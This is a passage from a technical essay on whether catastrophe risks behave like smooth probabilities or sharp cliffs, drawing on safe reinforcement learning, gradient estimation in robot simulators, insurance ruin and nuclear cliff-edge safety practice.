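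*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes finitely many possible worlds, states and actions. The agent passes some decisions to an advisor and performs close to optimally, even where some mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues point out that the advisor must take only safe actions and must sometimes take the best one. With finitely many states, the agent needs no measure of distance between them, but Kosoy's upper bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states.

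The most recent agent of this kind, described in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), is also simpler. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers it possible that something new will bring a huge, permanent penalty. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from novelty and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1. A 0.2% chance of a penalty of 999 is enough to cause this. The agent also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from its mentors.

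Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent won't be the first to trigger any event with a short enough description, and that its performance catches up with its best mentor's. Each extra bit in the description doubles the penalty the proof requires. For the robot, the event could be "aims past a certain line", with the line between the furthest point a mentor would go and the ledge. Placing a line in a narrower gap takes more digits, so halving the mentor's margin roughly doubles the required penalty. The margin mattered in a similar way under local generalization, where L could be as high as 1/m.

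All these guarantees replace the slope limit with the assumption that the truth is on the agent's list from the start. The robot with the faulty sensor violates this assumption because its list contains no world in which the sensor reads 3 cm too far. Bengio and colleagues note that if the truth is missing, the belief can still converge on the theories that predict the data best. They also describe two theories, one in which the agent must avoid harm and another in which it must avoid recorded harm. Both make the same predictions until the recording fails, so until then the data can't change their relative odds from those in the prior.

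Cohen and Hutter's list can include every world that a computer program could simulate, and Ebtekar and Cohen's safety proof uses such a list. Nobody can compute an exact belief over all those worlds, so Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is uncomputable. It also avoids beneficial novelties that its mentors would never produce.

A newer proposal limits what the guarantee covers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system trained only to predict, with a guardrail that withholds an answer if the system expects it to cause too much harm. The paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two factors: the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, at any given level of error, and the most that training can increase that share. This bound has the same form as the cap on risk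 for σ-smooth distributions and does not include a slope.

However, they measure safety against the ideal Bayesian belief given the available data, not against the truth. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and they treat whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question. If all the data about a ledge came from the faulty sensor, a predictor could meet this standard perfectly and still predict that the robot could safely go over the edge.

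## Can a steep risk be found by sampling?

Averaging over the skid gives the robot's risk a slope, but a planner usually has to estimate that slope from a limited number of runs. Depending on how the planner combines those runs, its estimate may not reflect the ledge at all.

### Two estimates of one slope

For the robot aimed at 96 cm, averaging the slopes of the 0/1 function gave zero instead of the true 2.7 percentage points per centimetre. Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021) proved in *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* that, for each jump, such an average leaves out the height of the jump times the density of the noise at that point. The robot's only jump has a height of 1, and the density of its stopping points at the ledge is 0.027 per centimetre, so the average misses the entire slope.

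The planner can instead ignore derivatives and weight each outcome by the skid that led to it:

estimated slope = average of f(x + w) × w/s²

Here w is the length of the skid (negative if the robot stops short), and f is 1 for a fall and 0 for a safe stop. The formula works because the target x appears only in the noise density inside the convolution integral, so we can differentiate the density without differentiating the jump. In 1,000 simulated runs with the target at 96 cm, about 23 end in a fall, and the skids in those runs average 4.7 cm. Multiplying 23 by 4.7, then dividing by 4 and by 1,000, gives the correct slope of 0.027 per centimetre. If the hazard were behind the robot, the skids that ended in falls would be negative, and so would the slope.

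This second estimate varies from batch to batch. With 1,000 runs at 96 cm, its standard error is about a fifth of the slope. The next table gives the number of runs needed to cut the standard error to a tenth of the slope.

| Distance from the ledge | Risk | Slope, in percentage points per cm | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 210 |
| 1 noise width (2 cm) | 16% | 12 | 580 |
| 2 noise widths | 2.3% | 2.7 | 4,400 |
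| 3 noise widths | 0.13% | 0.22 | 74,000 |
| 4 noise widths | 0.003% | 0.007 | 3.2 million |

About 100 runs in every row end in a fall, so measuring the slope this precisely with real robots would destroy about 100 of them, wherever the operators measured it.

With too few runs, the second estimate can fail in the same way as the first. At three noise widths, a batch of 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of containing no falls, in which case the estimated slope is exactly zero. At four noise widths, this happens 97% of the time, and in the other 3% the estimate is at least 30 times too high. The estimate is right on average only because these rare overestimates offset the zeros.

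Programmers can reduce the number of simulated runs by using importance sampling, which makes long skids more common and gives each fall a smaller weight to compensate. At three noise widths, about 300 runs are enough if the simulated skids centre on 6 cm instead of 0. But they must already know roughly where the ledge is.

### Replacing the step with a ramp

Many physics simulators replace true jumps with steep but continuous ramps. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) explains why this doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the simulated damage rises from 0 to 1 over one millimetre at the ledge. The derivative is 10 per centimetre on the ramp and zero everywhere else. At a target of 96 cm, about 0.27% of stops land on the ramp, so the average derivative is 0.027, as it should be.

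A batch of 100 stops misses the ramp 76% of the time. Every derivative in the batch is then zero, so the planner gets a slope of zero and no sign of error. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", because an estimate that is correct on average looks biased in any sample of ordinary size. A narrower, more realistic ramp makes this worse. Weighting outcomes by the noise avoids the problem, because the variance of that estimate doesn't depend on how steep the ramp is. With a 1 mm ramp, the averaged derivatives have about eight times as much variance as the noise-weighted estimate. The noise-weighted estimate has a weakness in long plans, since Suh and colleagues' upper bound on its variance grows in proportion to the number of time steps and noisy inputs.

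### Evidence from robotics

The 2021 paper sought to explain why reinforcement learning, which tries random actions, was doing well at tasks in which a robot touches things, while planners that followed exact derivatives often failed. It suggested that the randomness itself was helping by smoothing the jumps in motion that contact causes. Le Lidec, Montaut and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing*, applied the same technique to physical processes whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

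In one of the 2022 experiments, Suh and colleagues simulated a ball that hits a pivoting bar and sets it spinning. The ball transfers more momentum the closer it comes to missing the bar, but a miss is heavily penalized. The planner that averaged derivatives ended up missing the bar and couldn't recover, while the planner that weighted outcomes by the noise stopped at a safe distance from a miss. In another test, a robot pushed an object through a simulated spring. Averaged derivatives did better when the spring was soft, and noise-weighted outcomes did better when it was stiff.

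Suh and colleagues therefore proposed mixing the two estimates and relying less on the derivatives where the estimates disagree. In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed the bias, but found that the tolerance for disagreement had to be tuned separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. Their alternative rejects the derivatives if the outcomes vary more than the derivatives can explain. For the robot at the ledge, any batch containing both falls and safe stops would fail this test because all its derivatives are zero, but a batch without falls would pass.

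On three standard simulated tasks (balancing a pole, hopping on one leg and walking on four), Onoda and colleagues found that bias hardly mattered. Weighting the two estimates by their variances at each time step worked as well as or better than the other methods, even with much stiffer contact for the hopper and the walker. This is encouraging for teaching robots to walk, but it may not carry over to rare catastrophes. In those tasks, rewards add up over the whole run, so almost every run provides useful information, whereas nearly all runs at a safe distance from a ledge have the same outcome.

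Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, trained a humanoid robot to run, jump, fight and dance. Because averaging derivatives can't generally recover the effect of a discontinuity, they kept the simulated contact steep but continuous. Whenever a foot hits the ground hard, their simulator runs ten copies of the robot with slightly different positions and speeds and averages the resulting states. They tested the trained controllers in a different simulator, with five runs for each motion. Controllers trained with the softest contact fell in all 20 runs, and those trained with intermediate contact fell in 16. Those trained with the stiffest contact never fell, and they also worked on a real robot. The soft contact had let the feet sink more than a centimetre deeper into the ground than in the test simulator, so those controllers had learned to move on softer ground.

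Averaging states is different from averaging outcomes. According to *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, smoothing the motion step by step is generally a different problem from smoothing the final result. If a planner averaged ten of the robot's stopping points at 96 cm and then checked whether the average was past the ledge, it would find a fall about once in 8 billion tries, although the robot falls in 2.3% of individual runs. Aditya and colleagues used the averaging only for training and counted the falls afterwards.

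The most direct repair is to add back the contribution of each jump, which the averaged derivatives leave out. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* describes a 2026 estimator by Scheffler and colleagues that does this explicitly. For the robot, this contribution is the missing 0.027, but calculating it requires knowing where the ledge is. If the jumps' positions are unknown, the estimator combines the derivatives with a correction based on sampled outcomes, and is then unbiased for the smoothed problem under certain assumptions. This should help most where the outcome has smooth parts as well as jumps. When the outcome is purely 0 or 1, the derivatives contribute nothing and the correction must supply the whole slope, so the robot would still need tens of thousands of runs at three noise widths.

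### Smoothing an insurer's ruin

Insurance mathematics has a similar problem. *Risk and Extended Expected Utility Functions* (Ermoliev and Norkin, 2003) studies how an insurer can choose its contracts and investments to control the probability of ruin, which occurs when its reserves (initial capital plus premiums, minus claims and other costs) fall below zero before a set date. Any simulated history either includes ruin or doesn't, so a small change in the contracts usually doesn't change its outcome.

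Random claims may already make the ruin probability smooth. According to Ermoliev and Norkin, it is Lipschitz if the chance of the reserves landing in a narrow band is at most proportional to the band's width. Finding its slope is difficult. The existing formulas required an explicit probability density for the random quantities, which an insurer may not have, and they failed where the ruin probability had corners.

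Ermoliev and Norkin therefore add a small random amount to the outcome, here the reserves, instead of to the decision. The chance of ruin then changes gradually with the reserves, and the slope becomes an average of quantities that a simulation can calculate for each history. For the robot, noise in the target has the same effect as noise in the stopping point. For an insurer, noise in the decision and noise in the outcome have different effects, because a random change to a contract may hardly affect the reserves, while a random amount added to the reserves always moves them toward or away from zero.

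The added noise changes the problem slightly, so Ermoliev and Norkin let it shrink to zero as the search for the best decision proceeds.

### Starting wide and narrowing the noise

Suh and colleagues considered the same remedy in 2021, noting that a planner using smoothed gradients optimizes the smoothed problem rather than the original one. Their example is the function x² + 0.1 sin(20x), a bowl with ripples that can trap a planner far from the bottom. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation above about 0.12 removes all the traps. If the planner then gradually reduces the noise, the solution moves from near the centre of the bowl to the lowest point of the original function.

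At a cliff, narrowing the noise moves the solution toward the edge. The next table lists the best margins for the earlier agent, which gains 1 for every metre it advances and loses 1,000 if it falls, along with the number of runs it would need at each margin to estimate the slope with a standard error of 10%.

| Noise width in the simulation | Best margin | Runs needed at that margin |
|---|---|---|
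| 1 m | 3.5 m | 370,000 |
| 10 cm | 41 cm | 4.3 million |
| 1 cm | 4.6 cm | 48 million |

As the noise shrinks, the agent gets closer to the ledge, but its distance from the ledge becomes a larger multiple of the noise width. Falls therefore become rarer in the simulation, and the slope becomes harder to measure. With only 1,000 runs at a noise width of 1 cm, there would usually be no falls, and the planner would keep advancing. When a fall did occur, the estimated danger would be hundreds of times larger than the gain from advancing, and could move the target far back from the ledge.

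The planner should shrink only the noise it added. As that noise disappears, the margin settles at 8.9 cm if the simulation includes the robot's real skid of 2 cm. If the simulation leaves out the skid, narrowing the noise to 1 mm makes a margin of 5 mm seem best, but the real robot has a 40% risk of falling at that margin.

Gradually reducing artificial noise can also leave a planner with a worse route. Suppose the robot can cross a gap on a plank 10 cm wide or take a long detour. With artificial noise of 20 cm, it misses the plank 80% of the time, so the planner chooses the detour. With a real sideways skid of 1 cm, a robot aiming for the middle of the plank would fall off less than once in a million crossings. But a planner that makes only small adjustments as the noise shrinks will stay on the detour.

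### What a clean record shows

Outside a simulator, operators often have nothing but a record of safe runs. Suppose the robot has made 3,000 runs at the same target without a fall. If each run carried an independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of such a record would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The operators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk at this target is at most about 0.1%. In general, N independent runs without a fall give a limit of about 3/N. (If the danger comes from an unknown ledge and not from the skid, the runs are not independent, and 3,000 of them show little more than one.)

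By this calculation, the humanoid's five runs of each motion without a fall are consistent with a fall risk of up to 45% per motion. Even if all four motions are equally risky, the 20 runs together lower that limit only to 14%.

A clean record at one target is much weaker evidence of safety at a target closer to the ledge. If the skid is normally distributed, the shift formula gives the following limits after 3,000 clean runs.

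| Distance moved toward the ledge | Risk at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| Half a noise width (1 cm) | 0.5% |
| 1 noise width | 1.8% |
| 2 noise widths | 14% |
| 3 noise widths | 46% |

The operators would need almost 17 million clean runs at the original target alone to bring the 14% down to 0.1%. Another 3,000 clean runs at the closer target would do the same, but if the risk there really is 14%, they will lose a robot after about seven runs on average.

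The operators can learn more from the same 3,000 runs by measuring the skids, which gives them s to within about 1.3%. If they also know where the ledge is, they can calculate the risk at any target without seeing a fall, provided the normal curve holds for long skids. The longest forward skid is typically about 3.5 noise widths, or 7 cm, so the runs provide no evidence about longer skids. Suppose one run in 10,000 crosses a patch of oil and slides 20 cm. There is a 74% chance that this never happens in 3,000 runs, in which case the operators would calculate a risk of about 3 in 10 million at a margin of 10 cm, when the true risk is more than 300 times higher.

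## How does nuclear safety practice report cliff edges?

Nuclear engineers can't find the limits of a reactor by running it until it fails. Like the robot's operators, they have long records of safe operation and little evidence about rare extremes, so they have to calculate the probability of an accident. They also look for points where a small change would suddenly make conditions much worse, and they require a safety margin before each of these points.

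Several countries have adopted the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as national rules. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safety glossary defines a cliff edge effect as an instance of "severely abnormal conditions caused by an abrupt transition" from one state of a facility to another, after a small deviation in a parameter or a small change in an input.

In a 2016 commentary on its design standard for nuclear plants, the IAEA interprets "parameter" broadly to include the condition of equipment and the size of a hazard such as a flood. The worst result of crossing a cliff edge is a large release of radioactive material, but the failure of a single protective barrier also counts as one, so a plant can have several cliff edges in sequence.

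### What changed after Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 went over a series of cliff edges, a sequence that Takada, Itoi and colleagues recount in *Development of Seismic Countermeasures Against Cliff Edges for Enhancement of Comprehensive Safety* (2019). An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators and cooling systems started as they should. About an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high disabled the generators and the seawater pumps. The operators could no longer remove heat from the reactor cores, the fuel failed, hydrogen exploded in the buildings and radioactive material escaped.

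Floods are especially likely to create cliff edges. According to the IAEA commentary, the danger is greatest when one parameter can affect many systems at once. A plant may suffer no damage until the water rises above a certain level, then lose its generators, pumps and switchgear together.

The IAEA wrote its 2012 design standard before the accident. Among external hazards, it required a margin against cliff edges only for earthquakes. The revised standard, IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), extends the requirement to all the external hazards that designers must consider at a site. A new paragraph adds a stricter rule for the equipment that must prevent a large or early release if everything else fails. This equipment must have a margin against natural hazards more severe than those the plant was designed for.

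The commentary's minimum list of this equipment includes the containment structure, the systems that cool a molten core, an alternative power supply and the control room. Designers can comply either by designing this equipment for a more severe event or by showing through realistic calculation that conditions will stay short of the cliff edge. In the second case, they must work out how severe an event would reach the edge and how probable that event is, so they report both a margin and a probability.

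Designers can't rely on a low probability alone. According to the commentary, large or early releases from causes inside the plant should occur less than once in a million reactor-years in new designs. But it also requires designers to take reasonable precautions even when they meet a numerical target, and to protect the containment against a core melt, however unlikely the melt is. For some external hazards, it may be impossible to show that the frequency is below one in a million. Even the frequencies of the events that plants are designed to withstand, about once in 10,000 years, have to be estimated with models because there are too few data to rely on.

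### One measurement and two kinds of outcome

Engineers sometimes discover a cliff edge only when they vary the inputs of a simulation. In December 2000, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran a test called QUENCH-06, in which they heated a bundle of mock fuel rods in steam and then cooled it rapidly to study what happens when operators flood an overheated reactor core. Electric heaters in 20 of the 21 rods supplied the heat that nuclear fuel would produce in a real accident. In 2024, the IAEA published a comparison of four research organisations' simulations of the test.

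One of the four, Russia's Nuclear Safety Institute, ran its simulation repeatedly while varying the inputs within their measurement uncertainty. The results fell into separate groups, one of which had much heavier damage to the bundle, with extensive melting. In *Investigation of the Applicability of the System Reliability Analysis Method*, Ryzhov, Svitelman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same runs to find out why the results split. They classified the runs by outcome and measured how strongly each uncertain input affected the classification. Uncertainty in the electric power measurement explained most of the split.

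They found this consistent with the physics of the test. Hot zirconium, the main metal in the rods' casing, reacts with steam and gives off more heat. That heat speeds up the reaction, so a little extra power can start a runaway.

Reporting only the mean would have hidden the split. Suppose 90 of 100 simulations produce no melt and the other 10 produce 5 kg each. The mean is 0.5 kg, which no simulation produced. A reader given only the mean would expect slight damage every time and would have no reason to ask for a better power meter. Adding the standard deviation, 1.5 kg, would show that the results vary widely, but not that they fall into two groups. To show the cliff, the analyst has to report how many simulations fell into each group and which input separates them.

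The experiment took place once and the power had one true value, so the split comes from ignorance of that value. The split is also between simulations, and the real bundle may not have been as close to an edge as the simulated one. Maccari, Bersano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling Limit Surface Search Application to Identify Cliff-Edge Effects*, note that programs for simulating severe accidents contain strongly nonlinear and discontinuous processes, which can make their output chaotic. They propose mapping the boundary with an algorithm that learns from completed runs to predict which inputs lead to which kind of outcome. The robot's operators could do this kind of search only in a simulator, because it needs runs on both sides of the edge.

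### Fragility curves

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to separate noise from ignorance when they analyze earthquakes. A fragility curve gives the probability that a component fails at each strength of shaking, usually measured as peak ground acceleration in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The component's capacity is the shaking at which it fails. The noise is the variation in capacity from one earthquake to the next, which arises because two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a component differently. Engineers are also ignorant of the exact median capacity, which they estimate from calculations and a limited number of tests.

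They usually assume that both are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. If the median capacity is A, the probability of failure at a shaking of a is

p(a) = Φ(ln(a/A) / s_noise)

This is the robot's formula with the margin measured as a ratio instead of a distance. Each possible value of A gives a different curve, so the engineers draw a family of curves. Their average, the mean curve, has the same form but uses the combined width of noise and ignorance, as for the robot with poor brakes and a poor map.

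Suppose the best estimate of a pump's median capacity is 1 g, with a noise width of 0.25 and an ignorance width of 0.35. The combined width is 0.43. The pessimistic curve in the next table assumes a median of 0.56 g, and the engineers are 95% confident that the true median is higher.

| Peak acceleration | Chance of failure if the median is 1 g | Mean chance of failure | Chance of failure on the pessimistic curve |
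|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | less than one in a million | 0.26% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 g | 0.28% | 5.4% | 32% |
| 0.7 g | 7.7% | 20% | 81% |
| 1 g | 50% | 50% | 99% |

At 0.5 g the mean is 5.4%, almost 20 times the figure for a median of 1 g. About half of the 5.4% comes from the one-in-twenty chance that the pump is at least as weak as the pessimistic curve assumes. Someone who sees only the 5.4% can calculate the expected damage, but can't tell whether to buy a stronger pump or test the one they have. The family of curves shows that a test could change the estimate a lot.

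The curves also matter for backup equipment. Suppose the plant has two identical pumps and needs only one. Because the pumps share a design, they tend to fail together. Even if the noise is independent for each pump, the chance that both fail at 0.5 g is 2.0%, about seven times the 0.29% found by multiplying each pump's 5.4% chance of failure.

Engineers often condense the family into one number, called the "high confidence of low probability of failure" capacity. It is the level of shaking at which they have 95% confidence that the probability of failure is no more than 5%. For this pump it is 0.37 g. This is a conservative estimate of where the edge is, and it accounts for both the noise and the ignorance.

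### Redundancy is counted, but margin often isn't

Fragility curves turn a margin into a probability, but much of the probabilistic analysis of accidents inside a plant does not. That analysis uses event trees, which start from an event such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. Every path ends in success or core damage. In *On the Functional Failure and Quantification of Margins* (2011), Dumitru Serghiuta of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, writing in a personal capacity, argued that such analyses measure the benefit of backup systems but not of margins.

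Suppose the robot has two independent brakes, each of which fails in 1% of runs. An event tree that counts every run with a working brake as a success gives a risk of 0.01%, whether the robot aims for 90 cm or 98 cm. But with a skid of 2 cm, the risk at 98 cm is 16% even when the brakes work. Adding a third brake would lower the calculated risk by a factor of 100 but leave the real risk at 98 cm almost unchanged.

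Serghiuta gives an example from the CANDU, a Canadian reactor type. In a simulated loss of coolant, a more accurate model of the core raises the calculated energy in the fuel. The result is closer to the safety limit but still below it, so the change seems acceptable. The event tree still counts the outcome as a success, and nobody can say how much the risk has gone up.

Such changes can accumulate. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) responded to a concern that plants could lose margin while meeting every regulation. Operators were raising power output, extending the lives of plants and leaving fuel in reactors for longer, and the combined effect of several changes could exceed the sum of their separate effects. The agency's task group proposed replacing the probability of damage with the probability that conditions exceed a safety limit, calculated for each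 accident sequence. An event tree could then include a small chance of failure even on paths where every system works.

This would answer Serghiuta's objection in principle, because it replaces a sharp line between success and damage with a smooth probability. The result depends on how well the engineers know the spread of the conditions and where the limit lies. If the limit is deliberately cautious, exceeding it doesn't always cause damage, and the calculated risk will be too high.

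### Edges in the plant and edges of knowledge

A probability also doesn't account for a hazard that nobody has put into the model. Takada and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of cliff edge. A physical cliff edge is a sudden change in the plant itself, such as the loss of all its generators in a flood. A knowledge-oriented cliff edge is the point beyond which the engineers' theories, data and simplifying assumptions no longer hold. The plant may behave normally on both sides of that point, but the engineers' uncertainty about the plant grows abruptly there.

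Takada and colleagues find both kinds of cliff edge in the Fukushima accident. The generators and pumps failed at physical edges. The knowledge-oriented edge lay in the earthquake record, which covered about 300 years and had led seismologists to believe that the region would have no earthquake above magnitude 8.5. Further north, earlier tsunamis had reached about 20 metres, but simulations of them gave lower waves near the plant. Takada and colleagues conclude that this fortunate history led people to underestimate the threat.

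The two kinds of edge need different remedies. Engineers can move a physical edge by raising a wall or putting a generator on higher ground. For knowledge-oriented edges, Takada and colleagues suggest doing more experiments, comparing results from different methods, and installing devices that keep a plant's behaviour within the range that engineers understand. For example, bearings under a building can isolate it from much of an earthquake's shaking. The group also suggests making the change from known to unknown conditions gradual, but describes all these measures as still conceptual.

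A wide s doesn't cover an edge of this kind unless someone has thought of it. The pump's ignorance width of 0.35 represents doubt about its median capacity, on the assumption that the model of how it fails is right. If shaking could also knock a nearby tank onto the pump, none of the curves in the family would include that failure.

### The case against margins

A margin gives some protection even against causes that engineers have overlooked, which is the main reason to keep one alongside the probability. But according to Serghiuta, when ageing or new research has reduced the margin on a barrier, the industry has typically restored it by giving up operational flexibility or some of the margin in the performance of the safety systems. He argues that engineers need to measure margins partly to avoid imposing unnecessary caution on plants. The Nuclear Energy Agency's task group adds that engineers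 build in margins at several stages of an analysis and for specific accident scenarios, which makes it hard to relate these margins to the safety of the whole plant.

The same margin can also leave very different risks. The IAEA commentary reports that countries with low to medium seismic activity commonly check that a plant would avoid core damage in an earthquake about 50% stronger than the one it was designed for. Suppose a component's median capacity is exactly 50% above the design earthquake. Its chance of failing in that earthquake is 17% if its combined width is 0.43, like the pump's, but about 1 in 40,000 if its combined width is 0.1.

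Any margin also depends on where engineers judge the edge to be. According to the commentary, they are unsure both what conditions a plant will experience and what conditions would take it over the edge, so the margin is uncertain too. If the design earthquake is 0.33 g, the check is made at 0.5 g. The pump passes easily if the engineers compare this with its median capacity of 1 g, but fails if they use 0.37 g, the capacity in which they have high confidence.

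Designers can misjudge the hazard by even more. If they expect waves of up to 6 metres at a coastal plant, a 50% margin would protect it up to 9 metres, 5 metres short of the wave that hit Fukushima.

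## Is a smooth probability an honest description of a cliff?

Nuclear engineers report a margin alongside the probability of an accident because they don't want to rely on the probability alone. But there is a short argument that someone making a single choice needs only the probability.

### When the probability is enough

Suppose the robot's operators gain B(x) by aiming for x, lose C if the robot falls, and want the highest expected value. If f(x, u) is again the 0/1 outcome at x given the random or unknown facts u, averaging B(x) − C × f(x, u) over u gives

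B(x) − C × p(x)

The 0/1 function no longer appears in the calculation. Two floors with the same p(x) at every target call for the same choice, even if one has a sharp ledge and the other just gets more slippery, so the operators lose nothing by smoothing.

A reader who has the whole smooth curve can still find the ledge, because the risk there is 50%. The reader can also find the noise width s, which is the distance from the ledge back to the point where the risk is 16%.

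A single point on the curve is much less informative. A robot with a 2 cm skid and a margin of 4 cm has a 2.3% risk, and so does a robot with a 1 mm skid and a margin of 2 mm. If both move forward by 4 mm, the first robot's risk rises to 3.6% and the second's to 98%.

Even the whole curve may not be enough to recover a hazard's fine detail. On the floor with a 2 mm slot every 2 cm, a 2 cm skid makes the risk differ from 10% by less than a billionth at every target. In theory, someone could work out the slots from those variations, but no real measurement would be precise enough.

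The argument also assumes that all falls are equally bad. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb warns against treating an open-ended loss as a yes-or-no event. His example is Morgan Stanley, which correctly predicted the start of the subprime crisis but had protected itself only against a small decline, and lost billions when the crisis went deeper. The warning doesn't apply to a robot that any fall would destroy. If the depth of the drop varied, the operators would need the expected damage at each target as well as the chance of a fall.

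A more radical objection is that expected value is the wrong tool for catastrophes. Taleb, Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* that global ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. But a normal curve never reaches zero, so if the skid has a standard deviation of 2 cm, even a robot one metre from the ledge has a risk of about 1 in 10^545. If a fall were infinitely bad, the expected loss would be infinite at both one metre and 1 cm, and the operators would have no reason to prefer one target to the other.

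Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations that the Earth has survived for billions of years. For the robot, somebody would have to choose a cutoff. A cutoff of one in a million would forbid every target within 9.5 cm of the ledge and treat every target further back as free of risk. This creates another cliff, whose position depends on whoever chose the cutoff. Their argument is stronger when people take the same small risk repeatedly, but then the single-choice argument doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply when an optimiser or an opponent picks the target using facts that the assessor lacks.

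### Every normal curve has a finite slope

Describing a risk with a normal curve always gives a finite Lipschitz constant. Even if s is one nanometre, L is finite, at about 4 million per centimetre. The statement "the catastrophe probability is Lipschitz" is therefore true but uninformative for any ledge whose position is even slightly uncertain in this way.

No measurement could refute the claim that the risk is smooth, either. If the operators found that the risk was 0% at 99.9 cm and 100% at 100 cm, they would know that L was at least 10 per centimetre. They could still say that the risk was smooth, with a slope too steep for their instruments to resolve.

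Knowing L helps, but its value depends on the unit of length. A slope of 0.2 per centimetre is also 20 per metre or 20,000 per kilometre. The unitless ratio r/s is more informative, where r is the distance the agent moves before anyone can reconsider. Since L is about 0.4/s, a step of length r can add at most about 0.4 × r/s to the risk. The next table uses the exact limits for a single robot with s = 2 cm and L = 0.2 per centimetre.

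| Step | Step divided by s | Most that one step can add to the risk | Risk at most after one step from a risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.05 | 2 percentage points | 1.3 in a million |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 20 points | 11 in a million |
| 4 cm | 2 | 68 points | 0.3% |
| 10 cm | 5 | 99 points | 60% |

Whether the ledge is a slope or a cliff for the robot depends on how far it moves at a time. If it moves a millimetre at a time, its operators can stop when the calculated risk starts to rise. If it moves 10 cm at a time, one step can take it from almost no risk to a probable fall, even though L is the same.

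Stating L is enough to answer this objection when the number of rounds is fixed. Plaut and colleagues include L in their regret bound, so anyone who knows its value can check whether the bound is below 100%. Stating L is a less convincing answer for the claim that regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, because that claim holds for every finite L, however large.

If a floor is one metre long and the skid is 2 cm, the local generalization constant L can be as high as 40. With L = 40 and one measurement per state, the L × T^(−1/4) term in the general bound falls to 1% only after about 260 trillion rounds, or 8 million years at one round per second, even if we ignore the bound's other factors. The paper's special algorithm for states on a line would need about eight years if the mentor's policy had two segments. With a skid of 0.2 mm, the first time would be 100 million times as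 long and the second 10,000 times as long, although the risk would still count as smooth.

Smoothness assumptions can still be true and useful despite this objection, but they have no content until someone specifies s, the step size and, for a learner, the number of rounds. Often nobody knows s well enough to specify it.

### Not knowing the noise width

Suppose the operators think the skid's noise width is equally likely to be 1 cm or 3 cm. The definition of p(x) requires them to calculate the risk for each width and average the two results, rather than calculate the risk once from the average width of 2 cm.

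| Margin | Risk if s = 1 cm | Risk if s = 3 cm | Average of the two risks | Risk calculated with s = 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 2.3% | 25% | 14% | 16% |
| 4 cm | 0.003% | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 6 cm | 1 in a billion | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| 10 cm | practically zero | 0.043% | 0.021% | 0.00003% |

The shortcut slightly overstates the risk close to the ledge, but understates it by a factor of about 750 at 10 cm. Far from the ledge, the 1 cm skid contributes almost nothing, so the average is about half the risk for the 3 cm skid. Taleb gives a general version of this result. If the scale of a distribution is equally likely to be a certain fraction above or below s, the averaged density is higher than the original everywhere beyond some distance from the centre.

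Part of the difference is that the averaged curve is wider overall, with a standard deviation of 2.24 cm. But a normal curve of that width would still give a risk of only 0.0004% at 10 cm, about 55 times too low. The averaged curve is steeper at the ledge than that normal curve and has a thicker tail far from it.

This is a good objection to calculating p(x) from a best guess of s, but not to smooth probabilities in general, since the averaged curve is also smooth and accounts for the doubt about s. With the earlier gain of 1 per metre and loss of 1,000 for a fall, the best margin is 8.9 cm if s is 2 cm, but 12.6 cm for the averaged curve.

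However, the average hides how uncertain the operators are. A risk of 0.021% at 10 cm could describe a robot whose skid they have measured thousands of times, or one that is equally likely to have a risk of 0.043% or practically none. Someone who maximises expected value in a single choice would treat the two robots alike. Many people would prefer the first, because they are averse to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Flammer, Giroux and colleagues, 2025) shows that under quite general conditions, ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent risk with known odds, so that some investments are acceptable with known odds but not with ambiguous ones, and never the reverse.

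Aversion to ambiguity seems to have a modest effect on the best policy for climate tipping points. Lemoine and Traeger, for example, found that it slightly increases the best carbon tax. Their 2016 article identifies two ways it changes the best policy. It changes the weight a policymaker gives to a policy's effect on the chance of tipping, and the weight they give to the difference between the policy's effects before and after tipping. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, likewise found a very small premium for ambiguity, provided that policymakers can adjust climate policy and look ahead rationally.

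*The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* (Titton, 2026) calculates that uncertainty about the tipping point adds 12–50% to the social cost of carbon, compared with complete information about it. The smaller figures isolate the effect of disliking ambiguity, for policymakers who don't know where the tipping point is in either case, so Titton's larger premium doesn't contradict them.

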